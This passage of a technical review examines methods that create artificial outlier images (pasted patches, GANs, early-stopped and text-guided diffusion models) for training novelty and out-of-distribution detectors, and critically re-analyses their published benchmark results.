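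The main test was MVTec, which has photographs of ten kinds of object and five textures, with only 60 to 391 normal training images for each. The table gives average AUROC for networks trained from scratch.

| Training task | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Predict the rotation | 73.1% |
| Detect a thin strip of random colour | 85.0% |
| Detect a pasted rectangle | 90.9% |
| Detect a pasted strip | 93.5% |
| Tell normal, rectangle and strip apart | 95.2% |

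The best earlier method trained from scratch had reached 92.1%. Pretraining on ImageNet raised the CutPaste result to 96.6%. Rotation prediction scored 29.7% on carpets, so it usually rated damaged carpets as more normal than intact ones. Li and colleagues attribute its failure on objects partly to items such as screws, which lie at any angle in the photographs. The shape of the patch also affected results on carpets, where pasted rectangles scored 67.9% and pasted strips 94.6%.

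A network can learn to detect a pasted patch by its seams alone, but this shortcut does less harm than usual in defect detection because a scratch or a crack is also a break in the pattern. Li and colleagues still tried to keep the network from learning simple rules by taking the patch from the same photograph. Such a patch has realistic texture and colour, so the network can't detect it as a flat block of colour. This may be why pasted strips worked better than coloured ones.

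The drawback is that these methods define novelty narrowly. CutPaste training gives a detector no direct reason to flag a beagle, which has no seams or misplaced patches, and CSI's rotations provide little information about scratches.

### Letting the data choose the transformation

Mirzaei, Nafez and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Novelty Detection Through Adaptive Contrastive Learning*, try to cover both kinds of novelty by choosing transformations automatically. Their candidates are rotation, shuffling, noise, blanking out, CutPaste, an edge filter, blur and mixup. Before training, the method does the following:

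1. It applies each candidate to all the normal images.
2. It computes features for the original and transformed images with CLIP, a network pretrained on images and captions from the web.
3. It reduces each feature vector to a single number and measures how much the distribution of these numbers differs between the original and transformed images.
4. It converts the differences jₖ into weights that add up to 1, with wₖ = exp(jₖ) / Σ exp(jᵢ).

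During training, the method draws a random number of transformations according to these weights and applies them in sequence. The detector, UNODE, learns from both a contrastive loss and a binary loss. The contrastive loss uses only transformed images as negatives, so it doesn't push normal images apart. The novelty score combines similarity to the nearest training image with the binary output.

Mirzaei and colleagues prove that, for Gaussian data, training with outliers that are farther from the training data than the real ones increases the error. This is in some tension with their method, whose weights favour whichever transformation changes the images most. The published formula also uses the projected numbers where it should use their probabilities, so the exact calculation is unclear.

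UNODE averaged 92.5% AUROC over ten datasets when trained from scratch, compared with 82.3% for CSI. Their scores were close on CIFAR-10 (95.4% and 94.3%) and on house numbers, but differed widely on MVTec (95.3% and 65.6%) and on brain scans with bleeding (89.6% and 60.9%). UNODE used a larger network than the original CSI, so the transformations may not account for the whole gap. CSI's low MVTec figure may also depend on how it was run, since Lunardi and colleagues list 86.5% for DROC, a similar contrastive method with transformed negatives. Near-OOD detection remained difficult, and UNODE reached only 72.5% and CSI 56.2% with unlabelled CIFAR-100 as the normal data and CIFAR-10 as the novel data.

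A more direct test keeps UNODE fixed and changes only the outliers:

| Outliers | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 | MVTec |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.7% | 91.4% | 59.4% |
| Rotation | 98.5% | 87.9% | 64.3% |
| CutPaste | 98.6% | 83.9% | 95.0% |
| Mixup | 94.1% | 93.6% | 69.8% |
| Adaptive choice | 99.0% | 96.9% | 95.9% |

On MVTec, CutPaste alone scores within a point of the adaptive method, so most of the gain there comes from having CutPaste among the candidates. On CIFAR-10, training with CutPaste did worse than training without outliers. The paper reports an average of 83.6% for CutPaste over the three datasets, but its figures for the individual datasets average 92.5%. Using 92.5% reduces the adaptive method's lead over the best single transformation from the published 11.5 points to 4.8.

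Rotation lowered AUROC on CIFAR-10 in this test, although it raised CSI's AUROC by more than six points. This may be because UNODE's binary loss puts all rotated images in one group, which did badly for Lunardi and colleagues. How much a transformation helps seems to depend on the loss as well as the data.

Later work handles the choice of transformations in other ways. *Mitigating Spurious Negative Pairs for Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection* (2025) applies at least two strong transformations in random order, such as shuffling an image's pieces and erasing part of it. It also trains a classifier to recognise the transformations and uses it to set a threshold for discarding outliers that still look normal. Such a filter could in principle remove the turned planes that FIRM pushes away. *Needle in a Haystack* (2026) uses DROC to find rare cancerous cells on microscope slides, and creates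 negatives by altering the shape and appearance of healthy cells.

*Removing Geometric Bias in One-Class Anomaly Detection with Adaptive Feature Perturbation* (2025) objects to any use of hand-picked transformations. It argues that they bring in outside knowledge about the data, and that rotation is popular because it suits the standard benchmark. It perturbs the feature vectors of normal images instead of applying geometric transformations.

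## Generating outlier images with a model trained only on normal data

Rotating images or pasting patches onto them produces only the kinds of outlier that someone thought of. An image generator learns to make new pictures like its training pictures, so if researchers stop its training early or slightly alter how it generates images, its output might fall just outside the normal data.

### A GAN and a classifier trained together

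A GAN consists of two networks. The generator G turns a random vector z into an image G(z), and the discriminator D estimates the probability that an image is real. D is trained to tell real images from generated ones, while G is trained to make images that D scores as real, so G's images normally become more like the training data.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*, train the classifier at the same time as these two networks. The joint objective is the average of

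−log p(y | x) + β · KL(u, p(· | G(z))) + log D(x) + log(1 − D(G(z)))

Each network changes different terms:

- The discriminator raises the last two.
- The classifier lowers the first two.
- The generator lowers the second and the fourth.

The KL divergence in the second term measures how far the classifier's output on a generated image is from the uniform distribution u. It equals the cross-entropy in outlier exposure minus a constant, so the classifier trains on generated images with the uniform-label loss.

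For the hound classifier, the discriminator pushes G towards realistic hounds, and the KL term pushes it towards images that the classifier can't assign to any breed. Lee and colleagues expect the resulting images to lie in low-density regions at the edge of the training data. They also expect a classifier that learns low confidence on these images to have low confidence on everything farther out. *Building robust classifiers through generation of confident out of distribution examples* (2018) presents the same intuition.

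### Why the joint training is unstable

Lee and colleagues claim that their algorithm must converge because it lowers the objective at every step, but the discriminator's steps raise it. Opposing steps like these can fail to converge even in a simple game where one player adjusts a to lower the product a · b and the other adjusts b to raise it. If the players take turns making small gradient steps, they circle the balance point a = b = 0 without settling on it.

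The method also relies on low classifier confidence to mark the edge of the data, which works only if the classifier is already unsure about images beyond that edge. The outliers are supposed to teach it this. In their demonstration on two-dimensional points, Lee and colleagues avoided the problem by first training the classifier on outliers drawn from a box around the data. Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-distribution Detection*, repeated the experiment without this initial training. After much tuning, the GAN produced points close to the data, but they covered only part of the boundary and varied too little to improve detection.

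This may be because the classifier and the generator are both trained to lower the KL term, so the generator tends to produce images for which the classifier's output is already close to uniform. Those images are the least useful for training the classifier, since the uniform-label loss has no gradient when the output is uniform. An image just outside the bloodhound cluster that the classifier labels a bloodhound with high confidence would be more useful, but the KL term penalises the generator for producing it.

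The objective doesn't guarantee that the generated images will be close to the training data either. A perfect discriminator gives a probability of zero to any image that could not come from the training data, so the generator's loss is the same for static as for a nearly perfect image of a hound. The discriminator can move the generated images closer to the training data only if it is imperfect and its output changes gradually with distance from that data. If the images get too close, they become normal images labeled as outliers. On handwritten digits, the GAN of Lee and colleagues still produced some images that looked like digits.

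Vernekar and colleagues also tested whether a classifier trained to have low confidence on outliers near the data would also have low confidence farther away. They placed two known classes at (−10, 0) and (10, 0), surrounded them with ideal outliers, and tested on points from a much larger square. The classifier was still highly confident about many distant points, whereas one with an extra "unknown" class rejected them. Lee and colleagues had found the "unknown" class worse on images, but their outliers in that test were house numbers, which are far from the boundary of CIFAR-10.

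The published gains were large, but the classifiers were weak to begin with. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, joint training raised AUROC from 46.6% to 66.8% on house numbers and from 40.7% to 75.1% on photographs of scenes. Both starting values are worse than guessing. Hendrycks and colleagues later started from a much stronger classifier and gained less than two points. An optional term that makes the generated images more varied raised AUROC on scenes to 80.7%, but it also cut the share of house numbers rejected at the usual threshold from 25.4% to 13.2%. None of these test sets pairs a new class with familiar surroundings, as the beagle example does.

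### Stopping a diffusion model early

A diffusion model generates images by reversing a fixed process that adds a little Gaussian noise to an image at each step until only noise is left. During training, a network receives a noisy image and the step number and learns to predict the noise, with a squared-error loss. To make a new image, the model starts from random noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each step. Training involves one network with one loss, whereas a GAN trains two networks against each other. *Anomaly Detection and Generation with Diffusion Models* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists stability and variety as the main advantages of diffusion models over GANs.

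Mirzae, Salehi and colleagues (2022), in *Fake It Till You Make It*, use an unfinished diffusion model as their source of outliers. Their method, designed for one-class novelty detection, has four steps:

1. Train a diffusion model from scratch on the normal images. Track the quality of its output by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), and take the outliers from a point where the FID is about five times its final value. For one class of CIFAR-10, the final FID is about 8 and the stopping point about 40.
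2. Generate a set of images from the unfinished model.
3. Take an image encoder pretrained on ImageNet-21k, add a two-way output layer, and fine-tune it to separate the generated images from the normal ones. The first six layers stay fixed.
4. Store the feature vectors of all the normal training images. The novelty score of a test image is the sum of its squared distances to the two nearest stored vectors.

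FID compares real and generated images in the feature space of a standard network. It fits a Gaussian to each set and computes

FID = ‖m − m′‖² + trace(C + C′ − 2(CC′)^½)

where m and C are the mean and covariance of the real features, and m′ and C′ are those of the generated ones. Lower values mean that the two sets are more alike.

As in CutPaste, the two-way classifier serves only to shape the features, and the final score is a distance. A wolf can therefore count as novel even if it doesn't resemble the generator's imperfect images of dogs. However, only the generator is limited to normal data. The encoder, like the transformer that Fort and colleagues used, was probably pretrained on many of the "novel" classes.

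### Does an unfinished model draw something new?

Mirzae and colleagues argue that early stopping yields near outliers because of the loss. Let p be the density of the normal data and q the density of the generated images. Diffusion training lowers an upper bound on the average of −log q(x) over normal images, and this average equals

KL(p, q) + H(p)

The entropy H(p) is constant, so training shrinks the divergence KL(p, q). If training stops a little early, q should be close to p without matching it.

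However, a small KL(p, q) says little about what a typical generated image looks like. This divergence is large when the model gives too little probability to real images, but it hardly reacts to bad images that the model produces as well. *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (2015) gives an extreme case. Suppose a model copies the data distribution perfectly 1% of the time and produces static the other 99%:

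q(x) = 0.01 · p(x) + 0.99 · noise(x)

Then q(x) is at least 0.01 · p(x) everywhere, so KL(p, q) is at most log 100, or about 4.6. That is small for images the size of CIFAR-10's, where the log-likelihoods of different models can differ by thousands. The model is excellent by this measure, but a detector trained on its outliers would mostly learn to reject static.

FID would expose that model, but it doesn't separate new content from poor quality. *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017), which introduced the measure, shows that FID rises steadily as images get blurrier, noisier or more covered with black rectangles, and that it also rises when ImageNet photographs contaminate a set of faces. An FID of 40 could therefore come from sharp pictures of a slightly different breed or from badly drawn bloodhounds.

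Nothing in the training loss favours images of a different category. The generator is trained only on the normal category, and a partly trained model makes errors in reproducing it. Some of these errors may produce an animal that a person would call a different species. Mirzae and colleagues say that their images clearly differ from the normal class in meaning, and they show many examples, but they don't report a test in which people or an independent classifier named what the images depict. One of their measurements suggests otherwise. On CIFAR-10, the diffusion images had a density score of 0.87, where a perfect copy of the data distribution would score about 1. If that figure describes the early-stopped images, they lie almost as deep among the normal images as real ones do, at least in the feature space used for the measurement.

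If the outliers are mostly malformed hounds, the detector could still accept a well-formed beagle as normal, as with the scrambled hounds discussed earlier. The method could still work if fine-tuning makes the encoder more sensitive to finer details, so it needs to be tested with real novel classes.

### How much does the stopping point matter?

Mirzae and colleagues varied the stopping point on CIFAR-10. The table gives AUROC for two tests. In the easier test, the other nine CIFAR-10 classes are novel. In the harder test, the novel images come from the CIFAR-100 class that the detector separates worst. The first row gives results for the same encoder without fine-tuning.

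| FID of the outliers | Other CIFAR-10 classes | Hardest CIFAR-100 class |
|---|---|---|
| No outliers | 91.0% | 65.5% |
| Above 300 | 96.8% | 82.7% |
| 100 to 200 | 97.7% | 87.1% |
| 30 to 50 | 99.1% | 90.0% |
| Below 20 | 92.6% | 68.2% |

Images generated midway through training give the best results, as expected from the method. Below an FID of 20, nearly all the benefit on the harder test disappears, which is consistent with the earlier explanation that outliers falling inside the normal data act as label noise.

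Fine-tuning on the crudest images already gives 17.2 of the 24.5 points gained on the harder test. Mirzae and colleagues describe images from the first phase of training as extremely noisy and ineffective as anomalies. About 70% of the improvement therefore doesn't require near outliers, and closeness accounts for the other 7.3 points. A useful control, which the paper doesn't include, would be to blur or distort normal photographs until their FID is also about 40 and fine-tune on those.

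The paper calls the method robust, with at most 2% variation for reasonable FID values. That holds on the easier test for FIDs between 30 and 200, but on the harder test results vary by 2.9 points over the same range and fall by more than 20 points when the FID drops below 20. Without examples of novelty, a user can't predict this fall and has to trust the factor of five. The choice of k, the number of neighbours in the score, hardly matters. Results on the harder test stayed between 89.7% and 90.0% as k went from 1 to 50.

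Fine-tuning also helped the other four encoders tested, by very different amounts. On the harder test, an encoder that combines a convolutional network with a transformer rose from 50.0% to 85.9%, a ResNet-152 from 58.5% to 74.7%, and a ConvNeXt from 71.5% to 81.1%. The 90.0% in the main results is the highest score among the five encoders.

### Near novelty from real classes

The paper's main evidence that older detectors handle near novelty poorly is a drop of roughly 20 points in AUROC between the standard CIFAR-10 test and the harder one. PANDA, which adapts a pretrained network so that normal features form a compact cluster, fell from 96.2% to 76.8%. CSI fell from 94.3% to 76.1%.

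Part of that fall comes from the choice of novel class. The standard figure is an average over nine classes, while the harder test's figure is each detector's result on its worst class out of a hundred. Taking the worst of a hundred results would lower the figure even if no class were especially similar to the normal one. Some of the chosen classes are not similar at all. With aeroplanes as the normal class, CSI did worst on pickup trucks, and Transformaly, another detector with a pretrained encoder, did worst on clouds.

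An appendix describes a way to choose the novel class that doesn't depend on the detector. A classifier trained on the other classes is run on the normal images, and the class it predicts most often is treated as the nearest and used as the novel class. This method pairs cats with leopards and planes with rockets.

| Method | Other CIFAR-10 classes | Own worst class | Independently chosen class |
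|---|---|---|---|
| CSI | 94.3% | 76.1% | 84.3% |
| PANDA | 96.2% | 76.8% | 83.2% |
| Transformaly | 98.3% | 82.3% | 85.3% |
| Early-stopped diffusion | 99.1% | 90.0% | 92.8% |

When the classes are chosen independently, CSI falls by 10 points and PANDA by 13. The diffusion method still leads by more than seven points, which is the best evidence in its favour. The comparison with OpenGAN, a detector that uses GAN images as outliers, depends much more on which classes are chosen. OpenGAN's published result on its own worst classes is 50.0%, although the mean of the ten underlying figures is 18.8%. On the independently chosen classes, it reached 76.4%.

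The other tests with real classes cover aircraft models, car models, white blood cells and weather. In the results table from Mirzae and colleagues, the diffusion method averages 91.9% on these fine-grained datasets and Transformaly 87.5%, a lead of 4.4 points. Its lead over the best rival on any single dataset is at most 4.7 points. The paper reports a gain of about 8 points over the previous state of the art, but that matches the lead over PANDA, which averages 83.6%. The aircraft test is easier than it sounds, since no two of its ten models come from the same manufacturer.

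### A benchmark made of the method's own outliers

The anomalies in another near-novelty benchmark, CIFAR-10-FSDE, are a random sample of images generated by the early-stopped diffusion model, not images from real novel classes. The diffusion method scored 96.4% on it, compared with 87.4% for CSI, 75.0% for Transformaly and 57.7% for PANDA.

This comparison is circular because the method was trained to separate normal photographs from this kind of image. Even if no picture appeared in both training and testing, the same generator, stopped at the same point, produced the outliers for both, so relying on its artifacts would work equally well in each. The paper cites PANDA's drop of about 40 points here as a failure to detect novelties close to the normal data, but it could also mean that PANDA ignores poor image quality. If cats are the normal class and a generated picture shows a badly rendered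 cat, then by Ahmed and Courville's argument a detector of new classes should accept it.

A companion benchmark, CIFAR-10-FSGAN, uses GAN-generated images as anomalies. The diffusion method scored 95.1% on it, and CSI, the next best, scored 83.1%. The training and test outliers come from different generators, so the result shows some transfer, but only between sets of generated images. Neither figure should be averaged with the 90.0% and 92.8% on real classes.

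### Other generators and simpler outliers

Mirzae and colleagues also kept the rest of the method fixed and changed the generator. The table gives AUROC for some of the results.

| Outliers | CIFAR-10 | Weather | Blood cells | MVTec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.0% | 86.5% | 83.1% | 82.5% |
| BigGAN | 96.9% | 85.3% | 84.6% | 76.4% |
| StyleGAN-ADA | 97.8% | 82.4% | 85.3% | 80.5% |
| Diffusion | 99.1% | 97.0% | 91.2% | 86.4% |

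On CIFAR-10, images from either GAN give most of the benefit, but on weather scenes and industrial products they make detection worse than using no outliers at all. Mirzae and colleagues attribute this to artifacts and a lack of variety in the images. A GAN's FID also fluctuates during training, so stopping early doesn't reliably give images of the intended quality. Diffusion images helped on all four datasets, but the result on MVTec is about nine points below that of CutPaste trained from scratch. An unfinished generator distorts the whole image, whereas a real defect, such as a scratch on a screw, leaves most of the object looking normal.

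Later results raise doubts about whether generating near outliers requires a diffusion model. Sivaprasad and Fritz (2023), in *Don't Miss Out on Novelty*, fine-tuned their encoder against samples from a Gaussian approximation of the normal class. On CIFAR-10 against the nearest CIFAR-100 class, their detector reached 91.1%, compared with the 89.4% they list for the diffusion method. They also changed the encoder and added a second score, based on how much of the image the network's explanation doesn't cover, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the outliers. But it does show that a detector trained with much simpler outliers can perform equally well.

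The method takes a lot of computation because it needs a new diffusion model for each definition of "normal", or ten models for the CIFAR-10 tests. *Redefining Normal* (2024) used it as a baseline but could rerun it only on small datasets, such as handwritten digits, because generating the images took too much computation. *Out-of-distribution Detection Learning with Unreliable Out-of-distribution Sources* (2023) accounts for generators' mistakes by changing how the detector uses their images. It divides the generated data into non-overlapping artificial "ID" and "OOD" parts, trains the detector to separate them, and aims to transfer that ability to real data. *RODEO* (2025) instead gives the generator outside knowledge through words related to the normal class's name.

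## Generating outlier images with large pretrained models

A generator trained only on eleven breeds of hound produces mostly flawed images of hounds as outliers. Stable Diffusion, a publicly available text-to-image model, was trained on about five billion captioned images from the web and can generate a well-formed example of almost anything that has a name. It is a diffusion model like the one in the previous section, except that a written prompt steers each step of noise removal. It doesn't need retraining for each new definition of "normal".

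*Dream the Impossible* (Du, Sun and colleagues, 2023) points out that it is easy to write a prompt for a known class, but almost impossible to describe in words the outliers just outside it. Its method, Dream-OOD, therefore replaces the class name in the prompt with a vector.

### Dream-OOD step by step

Stable Diffusion converts each word of a prompt into a vector, called a token embedding, before it draws anything. A vector that matches no word also produces an image. Dream-OOD uses this as follows:

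1. It trains an image encoder on the ID data so that the feature vector of each photograph points in roughly the same direction as the token embedding of its class name.
2. Like NPOS, it adds Gaussian noise to vectors at the sparse edge of the data. It keeps the noisy vector farthest from the training data.
3. It puts this vector into a prompt such as "A high-quality photo of a bloodhound", in place of "bloodhound", and Stable Diffusion draws the image.
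4. It trains a classifier on the ID photographs and the generated images, with the same logistic loss on the energy as VOS.

The loss in the first step is

−log [ exp(T(y) · z / t) / Σ exp(T(yⱼ) · z / t) ]

where z is the photograph's feature vector scaled to length 1, T(y) is the embedding of its class name, the sum covers all known classes, and t is a temperature of 0.1. The word embeddings stay fixed. Training moves photographs of bloodhounds towards the word "bloodhound" and away from "basset", but they keep some spread, and the second step looks for the edge of that spread.

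It is unclear how far the noise moves a vector. The paper recommends a variance of 0.03 for ImageNet. Stable Diffusion's token embeddings have 768 dimensions, so noise with that variance in every dimension has a length of about 4.8, while the original vector has a length of 1. The noisy vector would point about 78 degrees away from the original and would keep little resemblance to the bloodhound in the photograph. If 0.03 is really the standard deviation, the angle is about 40 degrees. Du, Sun and colleagues show images that drift gradually away from their class as the setting increases, which fits a standard deviation of 0.03 better.

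### How much the choice of outliers mattered

Du, Sun and colleagues generated 1,000 outliers per class for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Training with these outliers gave an average FPR95 of 38.8% on ImageNet-100, compared with 48.7% for the energy score without outliers. On CIFAR-100 it was 40.3%, compared with 80.2%. Classification accuracy hardly changed. The test images showed plants, scenes and textures, and for CIFAR-100 also house numbers, so these are far-OOD results.

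On CIFAR-100, neither real nor generated outliers were clearly better. A detector trained on 300,000 real web images had a higher FPR95 (54.3%) than one trained on Dream-OOD's generated images, but also a slightly higher AUROC (91.3% compared with 90.2%).

Du, Sun and colleagues also tried simpler ways of prompting Stable Diffusion for outliers, with the same number of images each time. The table gives average AUROC.

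| Outlier images | ImageNet-100 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None (energy score) | 89.5% | 77.1% |
| Prompts naming other classes | 87.8% | 85.9% |
| Class-name embedding plus random noise | 89.9% | 88.8% |
| Class-name embedding plus noise trained to move away from the ID data | 91.5% | 87.7% |
| Average of two class-name embeddings | 90.8% | 87.1% |
| Dream-OOD | 92.0% | 90.2% |

The trained noise produces images that the paper says completely deviate from the ID data. Training on them still gave about four fifths of Dream-OOD's improvement on both datasets. Placing outliers carefully at the edge of a class therefore added little on these tests, but these were far-OOD test sets, where distant outliers should help most.

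### How NCIS finds the edge of a class

Dream-OOD trains its encoder only to place each photograph closer to its own class name than to the others. The training doesn't check that a typical bloodhound vector makes Stable Diffusion draw a bloodhound. In *Non-Linear Outlier Synthesis for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Doorenbos, Sznitman and Márquez-Neila (2024) argue that a vector that is typical among the encoder's embeddings may therefore produce an outlier, and an atypical vector may produce a normal image. Their method, NCIS, changes both the embeddings and how it samples from them.

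NCIS embeds a photograph by searching for the prompt vector that would best help Stable Diffusion reproduce it. It adds noise to the photograph and measures how well the model predicts that noise when given the vector. Starting from the embedding of the class name, it adjusts the vector in three gradient steps to reduce the prediction error. The resulting vectors are prompts that lead the generator to draw known bloodhounds.

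NCIS then learns the shape of each class with an invertible neural network. Suppose the vectors had only two coordinates, a and b, and one class followed the curve b = a². A Gaussian fitted to this curve would be centred inside the bend, where the class has no members. A layer that turns (a, b) into (a, b − a²) flattens the curve, because the second output is zero for every member of the class. A Gaussian describes the flattened class well. To make an outlier, NCIS can pick an unlikely point under this Gaussian, such as (2, 1), and run the layer backwards. This gives (2, 5), which is close to the curve because the curve passes through (2, 4).

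The real network stacks many such layers and adapts them to each class. Its layers preserve volume so that the network can't make the outputs nearly constant by shrinking everything.

Using Dream-OOD's training code and settings, NCIS lowered average FPR95 from 38.8% to 33.9% on ImageNet-100 and from 40.3% to 10.8% on CIFAR-100. Its outliers for CIFAR-100 included a leopard-print boot, generated from the class "leopard", and a green clay hamster.

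### Resizing had the largest effect

Doorenbos and colleagues measured what each change contributed on CIFAR-100, using 6,400 outliers. Stable Diffusion's images are much larger than CIFAR's 32 by 32 pixels, so they must be shrunk before training. Nearest-neighbour resizing copies single pixels, while bilinear resizing blends neighbouring ones. Each row of the table includes the changes from the rows above it.

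| Change | Average FPR95 |
|---|---|
| Dream-OOD's embeddings and sampling, nearest-neighbour resizing | 48.8% |
| Bilinear resizing | 33.5% |
| Linear model of each class | 29.5% |
| Embeddings from Stable Diffusion itself | 20.2% |
| Invertible network | 18.6% |
| Random choice between the two kinds of resizing | 12.8% |

The two changes to resizing account for 21.1 points of the 36.0-point gain, the new embeddings for 9.3 and the invertible network for 1.6. Making the changes in a different order might divide the gain differently. NCIS still beat Dream-OOD's outliers by 15 points when both used bilinear resizing.

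Doorenbos and colleagues conclude that the detectors rely more on low-level image statistics than on content. Performance seemed to drop most when training and test images had been resized in different ways, which doesn't change what the images show. This reliance is an artifact shortcut, and it probably affects other published results. On CIFAR-100, Dream-OOD accepted 70.9% of the images in one collection of scenes (Places365) but only 1.1% in another (iSUN), while NCIS accepted 8.7% and 1.4%. Content seems unlikely to explain a gap as large as Dream-OOD's, since both collections show scenes.

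### BOOD pushes features across a decision boundary

Liao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *BOOD*, keep Dream-OOD's encoder but use the classifier to locate the boundary. They classify a feature vector z by its similarity to the class names and repeatedly move it in the direction that makes its correct class y less likely:

z ← z + α · sign(∇ loss(z, y))

The sign function keeps only the direction of change in each coordinate, and the step size α is 0.015. BOOD measures distance to the boundary as the number of steps before the classifier's prediction changes. It selects the 5% of training vectors with the shortest distances, moves them across the boundary, continues for two more steps, and uses Stable Diffusion to generate images from the results.

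Average FPR95 was 10.7% on CIFAR-100 and 35.4% on ImageNet-100. Pushing randomly chosen vectors across the boundary instead of the closest ones raised the CIFAR-100 average to 44.3%.

However, the boundary that BOOD crosses separates two known classes. A bloodhound vector that crosses it may end up among the bassets, and using a good picture of a basset as an outlier adds label noise. Liao and colleagues recognize this risk, since some of their images turn into another class as they take more steps. The boundary may also be far from a beagle, as a blend of two breeds may be.

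### Editing a photograph instead of drawing a new one

Dream-OOD, NCIS and BOOD start each picture from random noise, so in a picture of a dog, the lawn and the lighting change along with the dog. *Diffusion-based Semantic Outlier Generation via Nuisance Awareness for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yoon, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) introduces SONA, which starts from a real ID photograph and is meant to change only its semantic content.

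SONA adds a random amount of noise to the photograph and then removes it under guidance from two labels, the photograph's own and a new one. At each step, Stable Diffusion predicts the noise once with a label c and once without. The difference, ψ(c), is large where the label affects the picture most and small where it hardly matters. SONA treats the places with the largest values as meaning and those with the smallest values as background, which it calls nuisance. For a bloodhound that is to become a cat, the guidance is

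−M · ψ(bloodhound) + N · ψ(bloodhound) + M′ · ψ(cat)

Here M selects the region that makes the picture a bloodhound, N selects the background, and M′ selects the region for "cat" after removing any overlap with N. The first term erases the dog, the second helps preserve its surroundings, and the third draws the cat.

The regions cover only a small share of the picture, and the model removes noise from the rest without guidance. How much of the lawn remains must therefore depend heavily on how much noise SONA added. Yoon and colleagues vary the amount of noise to get outliers that resemble the original to different degrees.

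The detector learns from a classification loss, the uniform-label loss, and a third term that makes the features of each photograph and its edited copy share as little information as possible. As printed, the uniform-label term adds up the softmax probabilities, which always total 1, so it would have no effect. A logarithm is probably missing. With ImageNet-200 as the ID data, Yoon and colleagues report an average near-OOD AUROC of 88.4%, compared with 83.3% for the plain softmax score, 84.8% for outlier exposure with real images, and 82.5% for VOS. They averaged results over five random seeds. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the edited images from that of the extra loss term.

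Shortcuts could be harder to learn from edited pairs than from images generated from scratch, because the background no longer distinguishes normal images from outliers. Both images in a pair would need to pass through Stable Diffusion so that its traces don't distinguish them either.

*Synthesizing Near-Boundary OOD Samples for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduces SynOOD, which also edits images. A multimodal language model, which can interpret pictures as well as text, writes prompts that suit the scene, and a diffusion model repeatedly repaints part of the image to match them. During the repainting, SynOOD uses gradients of a novelty score, such as the energy, to adjust the noise and keep the result near the boundary between ID and OOD.

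SynOOD uses these images to fine-tune CLIP as the detector. CLIP compares an image with the names of the known classes and with a list of negative labels, which name things outside those classes. Fine-tuning makes CLIP match the near-boundary outliers more closely with the negative labels. Li, Jiang and colleagues report that SynOOD improves on existing methods by 2.80% in AUROC and 11.13% in FPR95 on ImageNet.

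### GOOD steers with the classifier's own novelty score

As a diffusion model removes noise, it repeatedly estimates the finished image. *GOOD* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) feeds this estimate to a classifier trained on the ID data, computes a novelty score, and nudges the image to raise the score. The prompt names a known class, so the image starts out close to that class.

GOOD uses two scores, for separate sets of images. One is the energy E(x), whose gradient is

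−Σ pₖ(x) · ∇fₖ(x)

where fₖ is the logit of class k and pₖ its softmax probability. A step along this gradient mainly lowers the logit of the leading class. The other score is the distance to the k-th nearest training image in feature space. Energy guidance tends to make the whole scene more abstract, while distance guidance keeps the picture realistic and gives it unusual details, such as a cat with distorted fur.

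Energy guidance has the same weakness as Lee and colleagues' GAN, because it steers generation toward images that the original classifier already scores as novel. But fine-tuning on these images still lowered average FPR95 on ImageNet-100 from 48.7% to 32.2%. Distance guidance alone gave 32.9%, and the two together gave 30.8%.

The paper's headline figure is 17.7%, and the further drop comes from a different test score. The new score is w · D(x) + (1 − w) · E(x), where D is the nearest-neighbour distance and E is the energy after rescaling. The weight is

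w = 1 − exp(−a · KL(q_test, q_ID))

where a is a positive constant, and q_test and q_ID are the distributions of D in the test set and in held-out ID data. The score therefore uses the test set to decide how much to trust each signal.

That works if the detector receives a whole batch of novel images. If only one image in a thousand is novel, the divergence is at most a thousandth of its value for an entirely novel batch. The weight w then falls to nearly zero, and the score becomes the ordinary energy. For a user who receives occasional novel inputs, 30.8% is the more realistic figure.

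The table brings together the published averages for FPR95.

| Method | ImageNet-100 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Energy score, no outliers | 48.7% | 80.2% |
| VOS | 49.0% | 74.0% |
| NPOS | 44.0% | 46.7% |
| Dream-OOD | 38.8% | 40.3% |
| BOOD | 35.4% | 10.7% |
| NCIS | 33.9% | 10.8% |
| GOOD, energy score | 30.8% | |
| GOOD, combined score | 17.7% | 19.5% |

On ImageNet-100, the methods that generate images improve steadily on those that sample features. The CIFAR-100 column is less reliable. Gao and colleagues report an FPR95 of 48.3% for their own network without outliers, far below the 80.2% in the other papers, so GOOD started from a much stronger detector. They compare their result with Dream-OOD but leave out NCIS and BOOD, which have lower published figures. Resizing also strongly affects the results, so all the CIFAR-100 comparisons are doubtful.

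### Images too close to the ID data, or too far

Each of these methods has a setting that moves its outliers closer to the known classes or farther away. In NCIS, the setting is λ, a small constant added to the variances of the Gaussian. Doorenbos and colleagues found that detection generally improved as they lowered λ to about 10⁻⁶, which made the outliers more difficult. Below that, detection got worse because the images were too similar to the training data. Du, Sun and colleagues found the opposite problem with a variance of 0.2, which produced far-OOD images that did not help the detector learn a tight boundary.

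The most extreme result comes from a control in BOOD. Liao and colleagues used Stable Diffusion to generate images from the ID vectors closest to the decision boundary, without pushing the vectors across it, and trained on these images as outliers. The CIFAR-100 detector's AUROC fell to 7.8% and its FPR95 rose to 99.6%, so it almost always rated novel images as more normal than known ones. Label noise alone should leave the ranking near chance. The detector may have learned to reject the content of the known classes, which the novel test images lack. Classification accuracy was 76.5%, only slightly below the full method's 77.6%, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the failure.

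Gao and colleagues recommend using outliers at a mixture of distances from the training data. They generated images with 25 combinations of guidance strength, arguing that weak guidance leaves images indistinguishable from ID data and strong guidance makes them too easy to reject. Their experiments don't test this advice directly, since every version of GOOD in their comparison of components uses mixed strengths.

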